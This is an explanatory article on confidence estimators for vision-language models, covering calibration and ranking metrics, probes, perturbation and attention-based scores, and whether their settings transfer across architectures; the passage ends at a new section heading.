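# Testing whether confidence estimators for vision-language models generalise across architectures

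## Confidence scores for vision-language models and what it means for one to generalise

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. People use such models to answer questions about photographs, read charts and describe medical scans. The replies are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so researchers build confidence estimators: procedures that give each answer a score for how likely it is to be correct. They usually develop an estimator on a few models and then describe it as a method for VLMs in general. Whether it works on the next VLM is an empirical question, and an awkward one, because VLMs differ in their parts and most estimators depend on some of those parts. (Research papers also call these models large vision-language models, LVLMs, or multimodal large language models, MLLMs.)

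### From image to answer

Qwen3-VL-8B is a VLM from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Suppose someone gives it a 640 by 480 pixel photograph of a kitchen and asks how many cups are on the table. The first part of the model, the vision encoder, is a network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors. It cuts the photograph into 1,200 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector of 1,152 numbers for each.

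The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a connector converts them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the connector in this family as a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the required size. The kitchen image now takes up 300 vectors.

The last part, the language backbone, is a language model that takes in image vectors and text together and generates the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, image vectors are placed in the context in the same way as the vectors for tokens, which are words or word-pieces. The backbone then processes the whole sequence through its layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B), and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The backbone uses the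 last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, perhaps "Three", appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer ends.

Other VLMs share this overall design but use different components. Qwen3-VL also injects vectors from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the backbone, so visual information enters at more than one depth. Two VLMs given the same image and question may therefore differ in the width of their hidden states, the number of layers, and the points at which the image enters.

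### What a score is for

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to set a threshold and accept only the answers that score above it. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, list options for the rest: abstain, defer to a human, trigger a verification step, or send the question to a stronger model. They judge a score partly by the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate on those answers within a set limit. They tested twelve VLMs, which answered 61% of questions correctly on average. With an error limit of 20%, the best single estimator let the models answer 46% of the questions. A perfect ranking would have let them answer up to about 76%, made up of every correct answer plus enough wrong ones to reach the limit.

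A threshold of this kind only requires scores that rank the answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Other decisions require each score to match the actual probability that the answer is correct. For example, if a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human check, the operator should defer to a human whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. A score of 0.9 is useful for that decision only if answers with that score are right nine times in ten.

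### Calibration and discrimination

These two demands are called calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, while discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual metrics appear in *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight estimators on five VLMs.

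Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ answers into $b$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_j$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_j) - \mathrm{acc}(B_j)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_k$ and the outcome $o_k$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

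$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer (score $s^+$) outranks a random incorrect one (score $s^-$), with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Lower values are better for the first two metrics. For AUROC, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many papers multiply all three by 100. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use ten, while Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, use fifteen. A small difference between ECE values from two papers therefore means little.

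Here are ten answers, six of them correct, with two scores for each.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Score A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Score B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

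Score A ranks answers very well. Of the 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it scores the correct answer higher in 23 (all but answers 6 and 7), which gives an AUROC of 0.96. But its scores are poor as probabilities. All ten fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.946 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.35. An operator who took the scores at face value and accepted every answer above 0.9 would accept all four errors.

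Score B has an ECE of exactly zero because it gives every answer 0.60 and 60% of them are right. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. A score that gave 0.61 to every correct answer and 0.62 to every incorrect one would be even worse at separating them, with an AUROC of zero, yet its ECE would be only 0.014. The Brier score does not solve this problem, because it combines calibration and discrimination. Here, score B has a better (lower) Brier score than score A, 0.24 compared with 0.34.

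Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, end their method by adding one constant to the log-odds of every score, chosen so that mean confidence equals accuracy. Like any adjustment that preserves the order of the answers, this cannot improve a bad ranking. For score A, the constant is about −2.58, and the adjusted scores range from 0.43 to 0.88. The Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.16 and the ECE from 0.35 to 0.27, while the AUROC stays at 0.96. The remaining ECE comes from scores that are still too close together, and a step that also stretched them would reduce it.

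Real estimators can also do better on one measure and worse on another. On InternVL3.5-14B, one of the five VLMs that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested, a method that asks the model to assess its own answer had an AUROC of 70.8 and an ECE of 21.5. CCPS, a method that perturbs hidden states, had a better ECE (14.7) but a much worse AUROC (58.2). Which method is better for InternVL3.5-14B therefore depends on the use, and anyone claiming that an estimator carries over to a new model has to specify which property carries over.

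### Where a score comes from

A confidence estimator can obtain its score in several ways. It can ask the VLM for a percentage or for a verdict on the answer it just gave. It can use the probabilities the VLM assigned to the tokens of its answer, or draw repeated samples and measure how far they agree in meaning. With access to the VLM's internals, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the hidden states of the frozen model. Other methods perturb the image, the question or a hidden state and measure the resulting change. The estimator can also be a separate model, such as Pinocchio, built by Hayes and colleagues, which takes the question, the image and the finished answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct.

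### Three claims in one word

The claim that an estimator "generalises across VLMs" can mean any of three things, which differ in what a user has to redo when the model changes.

*Refitted generalisation* is the claim that the same recipe works when it is retrained on each model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test this. Their own method, BICR, is a probe that learns to give lower confidence when a black rectangle replaces the image, and they trained a new one for each of the five VLMs. Its AUROC ranged from 76.4 to 81.1. The claim would be false if, on some model, the recipe had labels and fresh training but still ranked answers no better than chance, or no better than a score that takes much less work to obtain.

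CCPS seems not to generalise across architectures. It reached an AUROC of 72.9 on LLaVA-NeXT-13B but 44.9, worse than guessing, on Qwen3-VL-8B. However, Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained only its classifier on each VLM. They kept the maximum perturbation size, 20, from the paper that introduced CCPS for text-only language models. For BICR, they searched fifty configurations for every model and random seed. The result is therefore evidence against CCPS with that maximum perturbation size, but it doesn't show whether CCPS would also fail with a perturbation suited to Qwen3-VL.

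The second claim, *settings transfer*, is that settings chosen on some models, such as a layer, a threshold or a perturbation size, work unchanged on others. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) relied on this claim when looking for individual hallucinated words in the answers of six VLMs. It set the thresholds for its token-probability scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B and used them on all six models, and every probe read the layer halfway up the backbone. One of the token scores reached an F1 of 35.4 on LLaVA and 16.6 on GLM-4.6V-Flash, where F1 combines the share of flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that are flagged.

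The figures do not establish that the borrowed threshold caused that fall. Probes that Shi and colleagues trained with labels also scored lower on GLM, at best 54.1 against 68.7 on LLaVA, so GLM's errors may simply be harder to find. To show that settings do not transfer, one would need a clear gap between two results on the same new model, one with the inherited setting and one with a setting chosen on that model.

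This test also applies to estimators that involve no training. Seifi and colleagues computed the entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens. On short answers, its AUROC was 0.62 at a sampling temperature of 0.1, the setting used to generate the answers, and 0.75 when the researchers reran the models at a temperature of 1. The estimator's performance therefore depended on a temperature that someone had to choose. They also fitted a separate decision threshold for each model and method, so their threshold results are not evidence that one threshold suits several models.

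In *frozen transfer*, the most demanding kind of generalisation, an estimator trained on one model has to work on another without any correctness labels from that second model. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested the simplest version on three text-only language models of about eight billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Ministral). The hidden states of all three have the same width, so a probe trained on one can be applied to the others without modification. Each of three kinds of probe did well on the model it was trained on and close to chance on the other two. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found the same between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in both width and depth. Matching dimensions are evidently not enough, because separately trained models learn different coordinate systems,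 and a direction that separates right from wrong answers in one is arbitrary in the other.

A near-chance score on the new model refutes frozen transfer for that pair of models, and is most informative when compared with the score of a refitted probe. Bakker and Louizos report both scores. To get around the problem of coordinates, they described each example by its angular distances to a fixed set of reference examples, and trained probes on those distances to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. The probe they selected scored an AUROC of 52.4 when applied unchanged to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5. Frozen transfer therefore failed even though refitted generalisation held, because the transferred probe did not detect information that was present in the new model.

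A frozen estimator can also rank a new model's answers well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on the answers of seven models and applied it to thirteen others, and the mean AUROC fell only from 0.862 to 0.814. They also reported calibration for four of the new models, where the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Readjusting the scores with 100 labelled answers from the new model reduced the ECE to below 0.09.

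Successful frozen transfer implies successful settings transfer, at least for the models tested, because a frozen estimator keeps its layer and other settings. The reverse does not hold. Which claim matters to a team depends on how much labelled data it can get. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained each probe on 20,000 labelled answers. A team that can get that many for every new model needs only the first claim to be true, while a team with no labels for a new model needs the third.

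### New data and new models

"Unseen" is also ambiguous, because it can mean new questions for a familiar model (data shift) or familiar questions for a new model (model shift). Shi and colleagues gave the same 1,500 image–question pairs to all six of their VLMs, so differences between the questions cannot explain differences between the models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained every probe on GQA, a set of short-answer questions about everyday photographs, and then tested it on six further datasets that included medical images and financial charts. Since they refitted the probes for each VLM, their results bear on data shift and refitted generalisation but do not test frozen transfer.

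An estimator can work across models and still fail on new data. The evidence for this comes from text-only language models. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports classifiers, trained separately for five models, that detect errors within one subject area but lose at least 0.16 AUROC outside it on all five. Classifiers trained on questions about code averaged 0.507 elsewhere. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval. They tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the directions they learned were almost at right angles to those learned from TruthfulQA. A researcher who refitted the method on each model, but always tested it on the dataset used for training,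 would have seen it succeed every time.

Conversely, a probe can hold up reasonably well on new data but not on a new model. Bakker and Louizos trained mathematics probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on the easier school problems of GSM8K. The probes scored an AUROC of 75.3 when the model stayed the same, but the same kind of probe fell to 52.4 on GPT-OSS.

How much a confidence estimator's performance drops on a new dataset depends on the model and on how much the dataset differs from the training data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a correctness probe that transfers between GSM8K and a set of olympiad problems with little loss, but both are mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on one dataset and tested them on others, in three models, and measured their margin over a rule that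 always guesses the more common outcome. In Llama the margin shrank from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points, while in Gemma and Qwen it became negative. Testing only Llama would have suggested that correctness probes transfer well between datasets, so a data-shift result from a single model may not hold for other models.

Few studies test one estimator on both new data and new models. Pinocchio's AUROC was almost the same on benchmarks left out of training (0.875) as on those included (0.877), but it fell by about five points on new models. Bakker and Louizos also changed both at once. Their mathematics probes scored 81.8 on the model and dataset they were trained on, 75.3 with new data, 78.0 with a new model and 70.5 with both. The combined drop was slightly larger than the sum of the separate drops.

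However, changing the model also changes the answers to the same questions and the share of them that are right. On the MATH test problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 43% of the time and Qwen3-4B 85%. An estimator with an average confidence of 0.85 would be about right for Qwen but would overstate Llama's accuracy by about 40 percentage points, even if it ranked Llama's answers perfectly. Such differences are probably part of why Pinocchio's ranking carried over to four new models but its probabilities did not.

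## What each kind of estimator reads and the architecture it assumes

A confidence estimator depends on a VLM for its inputs, which may be text, token probabilities, hidden states or attention weights. Every VLM writes text, so an estimator that needs only text can run on nearly all of them. Hidden states and attention weights differ in shape between models, and an estimator that reads them uses settings, such as a layer or a step size, chosen on particular models. Even an estimator that runs on every model assumes something about how the model behaves, so it may not work on all of them.

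### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) takes two passes. The VLM answers the question, then receives the image, the question and its own answer again and has to say whether the answer is correct, with the options "A) no" and "B) yes". The estimator reads the logits of the two letters, which are the raw scores a model computes for vocabulary tokens before converting them into probabilities:

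$$\mathrm{P(True)} = \frac{e^{\ell_B}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$$

Even this small step needs some adapting to each model. A model's vocabulary may have separate tokens for "A", "a", "(A)" and "A" after a space, so when Khanmohammadi and colleagues reimplemented seven published estimators for their five VLMs, they collected all the variants of each letter and kept the highest logit.

Self-Probing also shows the VLM its answer again, but asks for a percentage. A program extracts the number from the reply and divides it by 100. The method needs only text, so it works on models available only through a company's interface, provided the reply follows the requested format.

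P(True) and Self-Probing both assume that a model that has just given a wrong answer can recognise the mistake on a second look, and that it uses the confidence scale as intended. Khanmohammadi and colleagues picked out the questions on which a VLM's first answer token stayed the same after an unrelated photograph replaced the real one. On those questions, P(True) averaged 0.34 for LLaVA-NeXT-13B and 0.71 for InternVL3.5-14B. Accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap, since all the better-calibrated probes gave LLaVA slightly higher confidence than InternVL. A habit of picking option A would produce low scores under this wording, because A means "no". Self-Probing averaged between 0.87 and 0.94 on the same kind of question for all five models, so it hardly used the lower part of the scale.

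### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Prompt Ensembles rewords the question. A separate language model writes ten paraphrases, the VLM answers all eleven versions, and each answer $i$ of $T$ tokens receives the geometric mean of its token probabilities $p_t$:

$$c^{(i)} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

The confidence score is the average of the eleven values. The method assumes that an answer the model is sure of should stay the same when the question is reworded, but the formula doesn't compare the answers. A VLM that replied "three" to six versions and "four" to the other five, with a probability of 0.95 each time, would score 0.95. The method therefore relies on a model's token probabilities falling when its answers become unstable, which may be true of only some models.

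Token entropy needs only a single answer. At one position in the answer, with $\mathcal{V}$ as the model's vocabulary, it is:

$$H = -\sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}} P(w)\log P(w)$$

Next-token entropy is usually averaged over answers of several tokens. It uses no hidden layers and needs no training, but it assumes that a model spreads its probability more widely when it is likely to be wrong. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used average entropy as a baseline on four VLMs. Its AUROC was between 76 and 80 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and between 52 and 60 on objects named in captions, so it varied far more between tasks than between models. Entropy's ranking of answers may carry over to other models better than its raw values do. The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 for 32,000 tokens and 11.9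 for 150,000, so a threshold in raw units has no fixed meaning across models.

Token entropy also treats "three" and "3" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several complete answers, using another model to group those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples for the kitchen photograph give seven answers meaning three cups, two meaning four and one meaning two. The entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$. Ten identical answers would give zero, even if all ten were wrong. The method assumes that the VLM's answers vary at the chosen sampling temperature when it is likely to be wrong, and that the grouping model interprets the VLM's phrasing correctly.

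### Hidden states at a chosen layer and token

P(I Know) is a probe that reads the hidden state of the last prompt token at the backbone's final layer, before the VLM has written anything. SAPLMA also reads the final layer, but at the last token of the finished answer. The original version was designed for self-contained statements and read only the statement. An answer like "red" is neither right nor wrong without the question and the image, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted SAPLMA for VLMs by running the image, question and answer through the model together before reading the last token's hidden state.

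Both probes assume that information about correctness is available at one particular layer and token. "The last prompt token" sounds like the same place in every model, but each model wraps the user's question in its own template, so the token may be a line break in one and a marker for the start of the reply in another. The hidden states differ in shape as well. These are the dimensions of the five backbones:

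| Model | Hidden width | Layers | Depth of layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2,560 | 30 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4,096 | 36 | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 5,120 | 40 | 50% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5,120 | 40 | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 | 62 | 32% |

A probe's first layer needs one weight for each hidden dimension in each of its units. SAPLMA starts with 256 units, so it has about 0.7 million trainable parameters on DeepSeek-VL2 and 1.4 million on Gemma-3. Weights trained on one of these models cannot be multiplied with a hidden state from the other, so the program stops. Reusing a layer number from another model causes a problem that is harder to notice, because the program still runs. Code that reads layer 20 works on all five models, but it reads a state two thirds of the way through DeepSeek-VL2 and one third of the way through Gemma-3.

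*InternalInspector $I^2$* (2024) describes an estimator that reads every layer, which avoids having to choose one. At the final token, it collects three vectors from each layer: the hidden state, the output of the attention step, and the output of the feed-forward step, a small network that processes each token separately. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stacked these into an image-like array, with one row per layer, one column per hidden dimension and one channel for each kind of vector, and trained an image-recognition network on it. This network averages over rows and columns before its last stage, so it accepts models of any width and depth and always has 11.3 million parameters.

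An image network can accept hidden states of different shapes, but it assumes that neighbouring values are related, as neighbouring pixels are. The order of hidden dimensions in a language model is arbitrary, so column 100 has no special relation to column 101. Separately trained models also use different coordinates, so an estimator that can run on any model must still be trained from scratch for each one.

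Zhang and colleagues propose VIB-Probe, which reads the output of every attention head in every layer, and describe it for models built like LLaVA. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer, each of which computes its own weighting of the earlier tokens. The five models above have between 960 heads (DeepSeek-VL2) and 1,984 heads (Gemma-3) across all layers.

### A fixed push on the final hidden state

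CCPS tests how easily a small disturbance would change the answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, set out the steps. For each answer token $t$, CCPS takes the final hidden state $h_0$ that produced the token and finds the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest. The logit of each vocabulary token $v$ is $w_v \cdot h_0$, where $w_v$ is that token's row in the model's output matrix, so the direction has a simple form:

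$$J = \nabla_{h_0}\bigl(-\log p_t\bigr) = \sum_{v} p_v w_v - w_t, \qquad d = \frac{J}{\lVert J\rVert}$$

CCPS then moves the hidden state along $d$ in five equal steps up to a maximum of 20:

$$h_s = h_0 + \varepsilon_s d, \qquad \varepsilon_s \in \{4, 8, 12, 16, 20\}$$

The estimator recomputes the token probabilities after each step. It then extracts features such as the step at which another token becomes the most probable and how far the distribution has moved. The VLM version feeds 75 features per token into a classifier with 21,778 parameters. Because the features are summaries, the classifier is the same size for every model, whatever the model's width.

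The obstacle is the maximum step size of 20 in CCPS. A simplified case shows why it could matter. Suppose only two tokens are in play, $t$ and a rival $v$. Then $d$ points from $w_t$ towards $w_v$, and a step of size $\varepsilon$ cuts the logit lead of $t$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w_v - w_t\rVert$. In a model where that distance is 1 and leads range from 1 to 15, the five steps cut the lead by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Answers with small leads flip early and those with large leads flip late, and CCPS relies on this difference. In a second model with the same leads but a distance of 5, the first step already cuts the lead by 20, so every answer flips at that step and the flip feature is the same for all of them.

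In their 2025 paper, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the maximum of 20 on four text-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. AUROC was on average 6 points higher than for the strongest earlier method, so one setting worked across several text-only families. It is still unknown whether this kind of saturation caused the below-chance result on Qwen3-VL-8B. An easy check would be to count how many tokens flip at the smallest step and how many never flip. If nearly all the tokens fall into one of those groups, the step size is wrong for the model.

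### Attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, detect hallucinated objects from attention weights, the shares by which a token draws on each earlier token. For a generated object word $y$, they add up the weights $A$ on all $n$ image tokens in layer $\ell$ and head $h$. Their score, SVAR, averages this over the $H$ heads and sums it over layers 5 to 18:

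$$\mathrm{SVAR}(y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(\ell,h)}(y, v_i)$$

The score lies between 0 and 14, and a low value suggests that the object is not in the picture.

The layer range came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. Jiang and colleagues had it describe 2,000 photographs and collected 4,397 words for objects that were present and 1,842 for objects that were not. Attention from the real object words to the image was high throughout layers 5 to 26. To divide this range, they applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states of image tokens at intermediate layers and checked which word scored highest. These words began to fit the image only from layer 19, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that the earlier layers gather visual information and the later ones interpret it. The difference between real and hallucinated objects was clearest in layers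 5 to 18. They also trained a small network on the attention values from each of four layer ranges. Layers 5 to 18 gave the best results, though the other layers also contained useful information.

They repeated the analysis on two other VLMs, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, and report consistent findings. However, the range of layers 5 to 18 comes from a 32-layer model. The same relative depth in Gemma-3, which has 62 layers, would be roughly layers 10 to 35.

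The number of image tokens can also distort SVAR. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 per image and MiniGPT-4 uses 32. If attention were spread evenly over the image and 60 text tokens, the image would receive 91% of it in LLaVA-1.5 and 35% in MiniGPT-4. SVAR would then be 12.7 and 4.9, even if both answers were equally well grounded. Real attention is uneven, but a threshold from one model can't be assumed to suit another. In a model like Qwen3-VL, where larger images produce more tokens, the score could also shift with image size.

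Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, compared SVAR with other detectors on three VLMs. They define it with layers 5 to 18, and the only detailed configuration they list is for LLaVA. These are the AUROCs on yes/no questions about photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset:

| Model | SVAR | Token entropy | DHCP |
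|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 72.2 | 89.9 | 78.8 |

SVAR and entropy perform equally well on LLaVA, the model Jiang and colleagues used to choose SVAR's layers. On the other two models, SVAR falls by 14 to 19 points while entropy improves, so the drop is unlikely to be simply because those models' errors are harder to detect. The third method, DHCP, trains a classifier on the attention to each image position in every layer. It does almost as well on Qwen as on LLaVA, so Qwen's attention weights contain the information needed to detect errors, but SVAR's formula misses most of it.

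The caption results make it harder to attribute SVAR's loss on InternVL to its layer range alone, though that is the obvious explanation. SVAR scored higher on captions with InternVL (82.5) than with LLaVA (80.9) or Qwen (74.2). If layers 5 to 18 were simply the wrong ones to read in InternVL, the caption score should have been lower too. DHCP also differs from SVAR in more than its choice of layers, because it uses labels and positions. Measuring how much of the loss the range explains would require rerunning SVAR with a range chosen separately for each model.

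DHCP's LLaVA configuration also fixes the input size, padding each layer's attention to 576 image positions and feeding them all into the classifier. For a model that turns a large picture into 1,200 tokens, the classifier would need a new input format as well as new weights.

### Which layer and which token: HALP

The most systematic search for the right place to read is by Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*. They trained probes to predict, before a VLM writes anything, whether its answer will contain a hallucination. They drew 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, ran eight VLMs on them, and had GPT-4 label the answers. The probes read one of three things: the vision encoder's output averaged over the image (visual features), the backbone's hidden state at the last image token (vision token), or its hidden state at the last token of the question (query token). Each probe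 was a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, trained afresh for every model and position. With the two backbone states taken from the final layer, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Visual features | Vision token | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
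| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |
| Average | 0.694 | 0.685 | 0.873 |

(The description of the experiment lists LLaVA-1.5-8B and links to LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it is unclear which LLaVA the third row refers to.)

The abstract states that visual or middle-layer features "dominate in a few architectures" and gives Qwen2.5-VL as the example, with about 0.79 from visual features alone. That is the highest visual-only score of the eight models, but it is well below the 0.915 from Qwen's own query token. The query token wins in seven of the eight models, and FastVLM is the only exception. Where models really do differ is in the best depth for reading the query token:

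| Model | First layer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.717 | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.932 | **0.935** |
| FastVLM-7B | **0.672** | 0.662 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.905 | **0.905** | 0.903 |
| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.768 | 0.859 | **0.937** | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.879 | **0.922** | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.862 | 0.830 | **0.926** | 0.918 | 0.896 |
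| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.907 | **0.931** | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.897 | 0.906 | **0.927** | 0.901 |

The final layer, which P(I Know) and SAPLMA both read in the five-model comparison, is best only for Gemma. On the seven models where the query token works, using the final layer lowers AUROC by up to 0.03 compared with each model's best layer, while using a layer three quarters of the way up lowers it by less than 0.01. These differences are close to the sampling error. Each validation set had 2,000 questions and the models hallucinated on roughly 6% to 16% of them, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of between 0.01 and 0.02. A relative depth therefore seems to carry over reasonably well across these seven models, though an absolute layer number would not.

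FastVLM is different, since no depth gives more than 0.67. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that it combines visual and textual information differently. Another possible explanation is that the script read the wrong token. Some VLMs replace a single placeholder in the prompt with hundreds of image vectors inside the model, so the last question token has a different position among the hidden states than in the prompt. A script that overlooked this would make the probe look weak for reasons unrelated to FastVLM's design.

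### Could the probes be recognising the dataset?

All these AUROCs come from a random split. Kogilathota and colleagues used 80% of the questions for training and 20% for validation, with the same proportions of hallucination types in each. Every benchmark therefore appears in both parts. The benchmarks range from yes/no questions about objects to HaloQuest, whose questions are meant to mislead. A probe could predict hallucinations fairly well by recognising the type of question, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

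The average hallucination rates reported for eight subject domains, which run from 6% to 47%, give an idea of the size of this effect. A score based only on the average rate of each question's domain would have an AUROC of about 0.64, not far below the 0.69 that visual features reach on average. The visual-features probe never receives the question, so it has to give the same score to every question about an image. Whatever it detects must be a property of the picture, such as how hard it is or which benchmark it comes from.

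Images probably leak across the split as well. Nearly 4,000 of the questions come from AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images, according to Wen and colleagues. With about four questions per image, a random split puts most validation images in the training set too. Wen and colleagues split their own caption data by image to prevent this.

The query-token results are harder to dismiss. Within single domains, the average AUROC was about 0.86 for attribute recognition and for visual understanding, so the probes do more than recognise the domain. They did much worse on questions about knowledge and identity (0.69) and about time and video (0.46, though from only 170 questions). But a domain can mix questions from several benchmarks, so the probes may be recognising the benchmark. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi4-VL, the query token already gives 0.86, when the model has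 had very little opportunity to relate the question to the image. The wording of the question is a more likely source of that score. Holding out entire benchmarks, or computing the AUROC within each one, would show how much of the 0.9 remains. Until then, the comparison between layers partly measures how easily the type of question can be read from each layer.

### Failing to run, working less well, needing new settings

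Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to compare their probe with VCD and MemVR, which change a VLM's answers to reduce hallucinations, but neither method's published code ran on the newer VLMs. Both methods modify internal parts of the software that have since changed. VCD computes the next-token probabilities twice, with the original image and with a noisy copy, and favours tokens that the original supports more strongly. MemVR feeds the image vectors back in through the feed-forward step of a middle layer when the model appears uncertain.

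For VCD this is an engineering problem, since any VLM can process two images. MemVR has a more fundamental problem with DeepSeek-VL2, a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones and sends each token through only a few of them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no counterpart there to the dense network that MemVR modifies. Someone could invent one, but the result would be a new method that needs its own tests. InternalInspector also uses the feed-forward step, but it ran on DeepSeek-VL2 because it only reads the step's output.

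They therefore went back to the older models the methods were designed for. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, their rerun of VCD reached 82.98% accuracy on POPE, against the published 83.16%, and MemVR came within 0.05 points of its published figure. They then derived a confidence score from each method. The score based on VCD had an AUROC of 0.775 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.647 on Qwen-VL-Chat, another model VCD's designers had used. A method can thus run as intended on two models and still yield a much less informative score on one of them. The score based on MemVR was no better than chance on either model, but this is little evidence about architecture because MemVR was not designed to produce a score.

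A method that cannot run on a new architecture may need new code (VCD), new weights (a probe applied to a model of a different width) or a new design (MemVR in a mixture of experts). Only the need for a new design is a limit of the idea itself. When a method runs but scores lower, new settings may restore the score. They do for Llama-3.2-Vision in HALP, where moving the query-token probe from the final layer to the middle one raises the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.926. For FastVLM, probes retrained at five depths all remained weak, so changing the layer does not help, although probing a different token does slightly better.

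SVAR on Qwen2.5-VL and CCPS on Qwen3-VL could belong to either group. Comparing each method's results under inherited and retuned settings would show which, provided a second estimator scores the same answers. If the retuned method still performs poorly while the other estimator does well, as entropy did on Qwen2.5-VL, the method depends on something the model lacks.

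## Choosing the models: what a panel varies and what its members share

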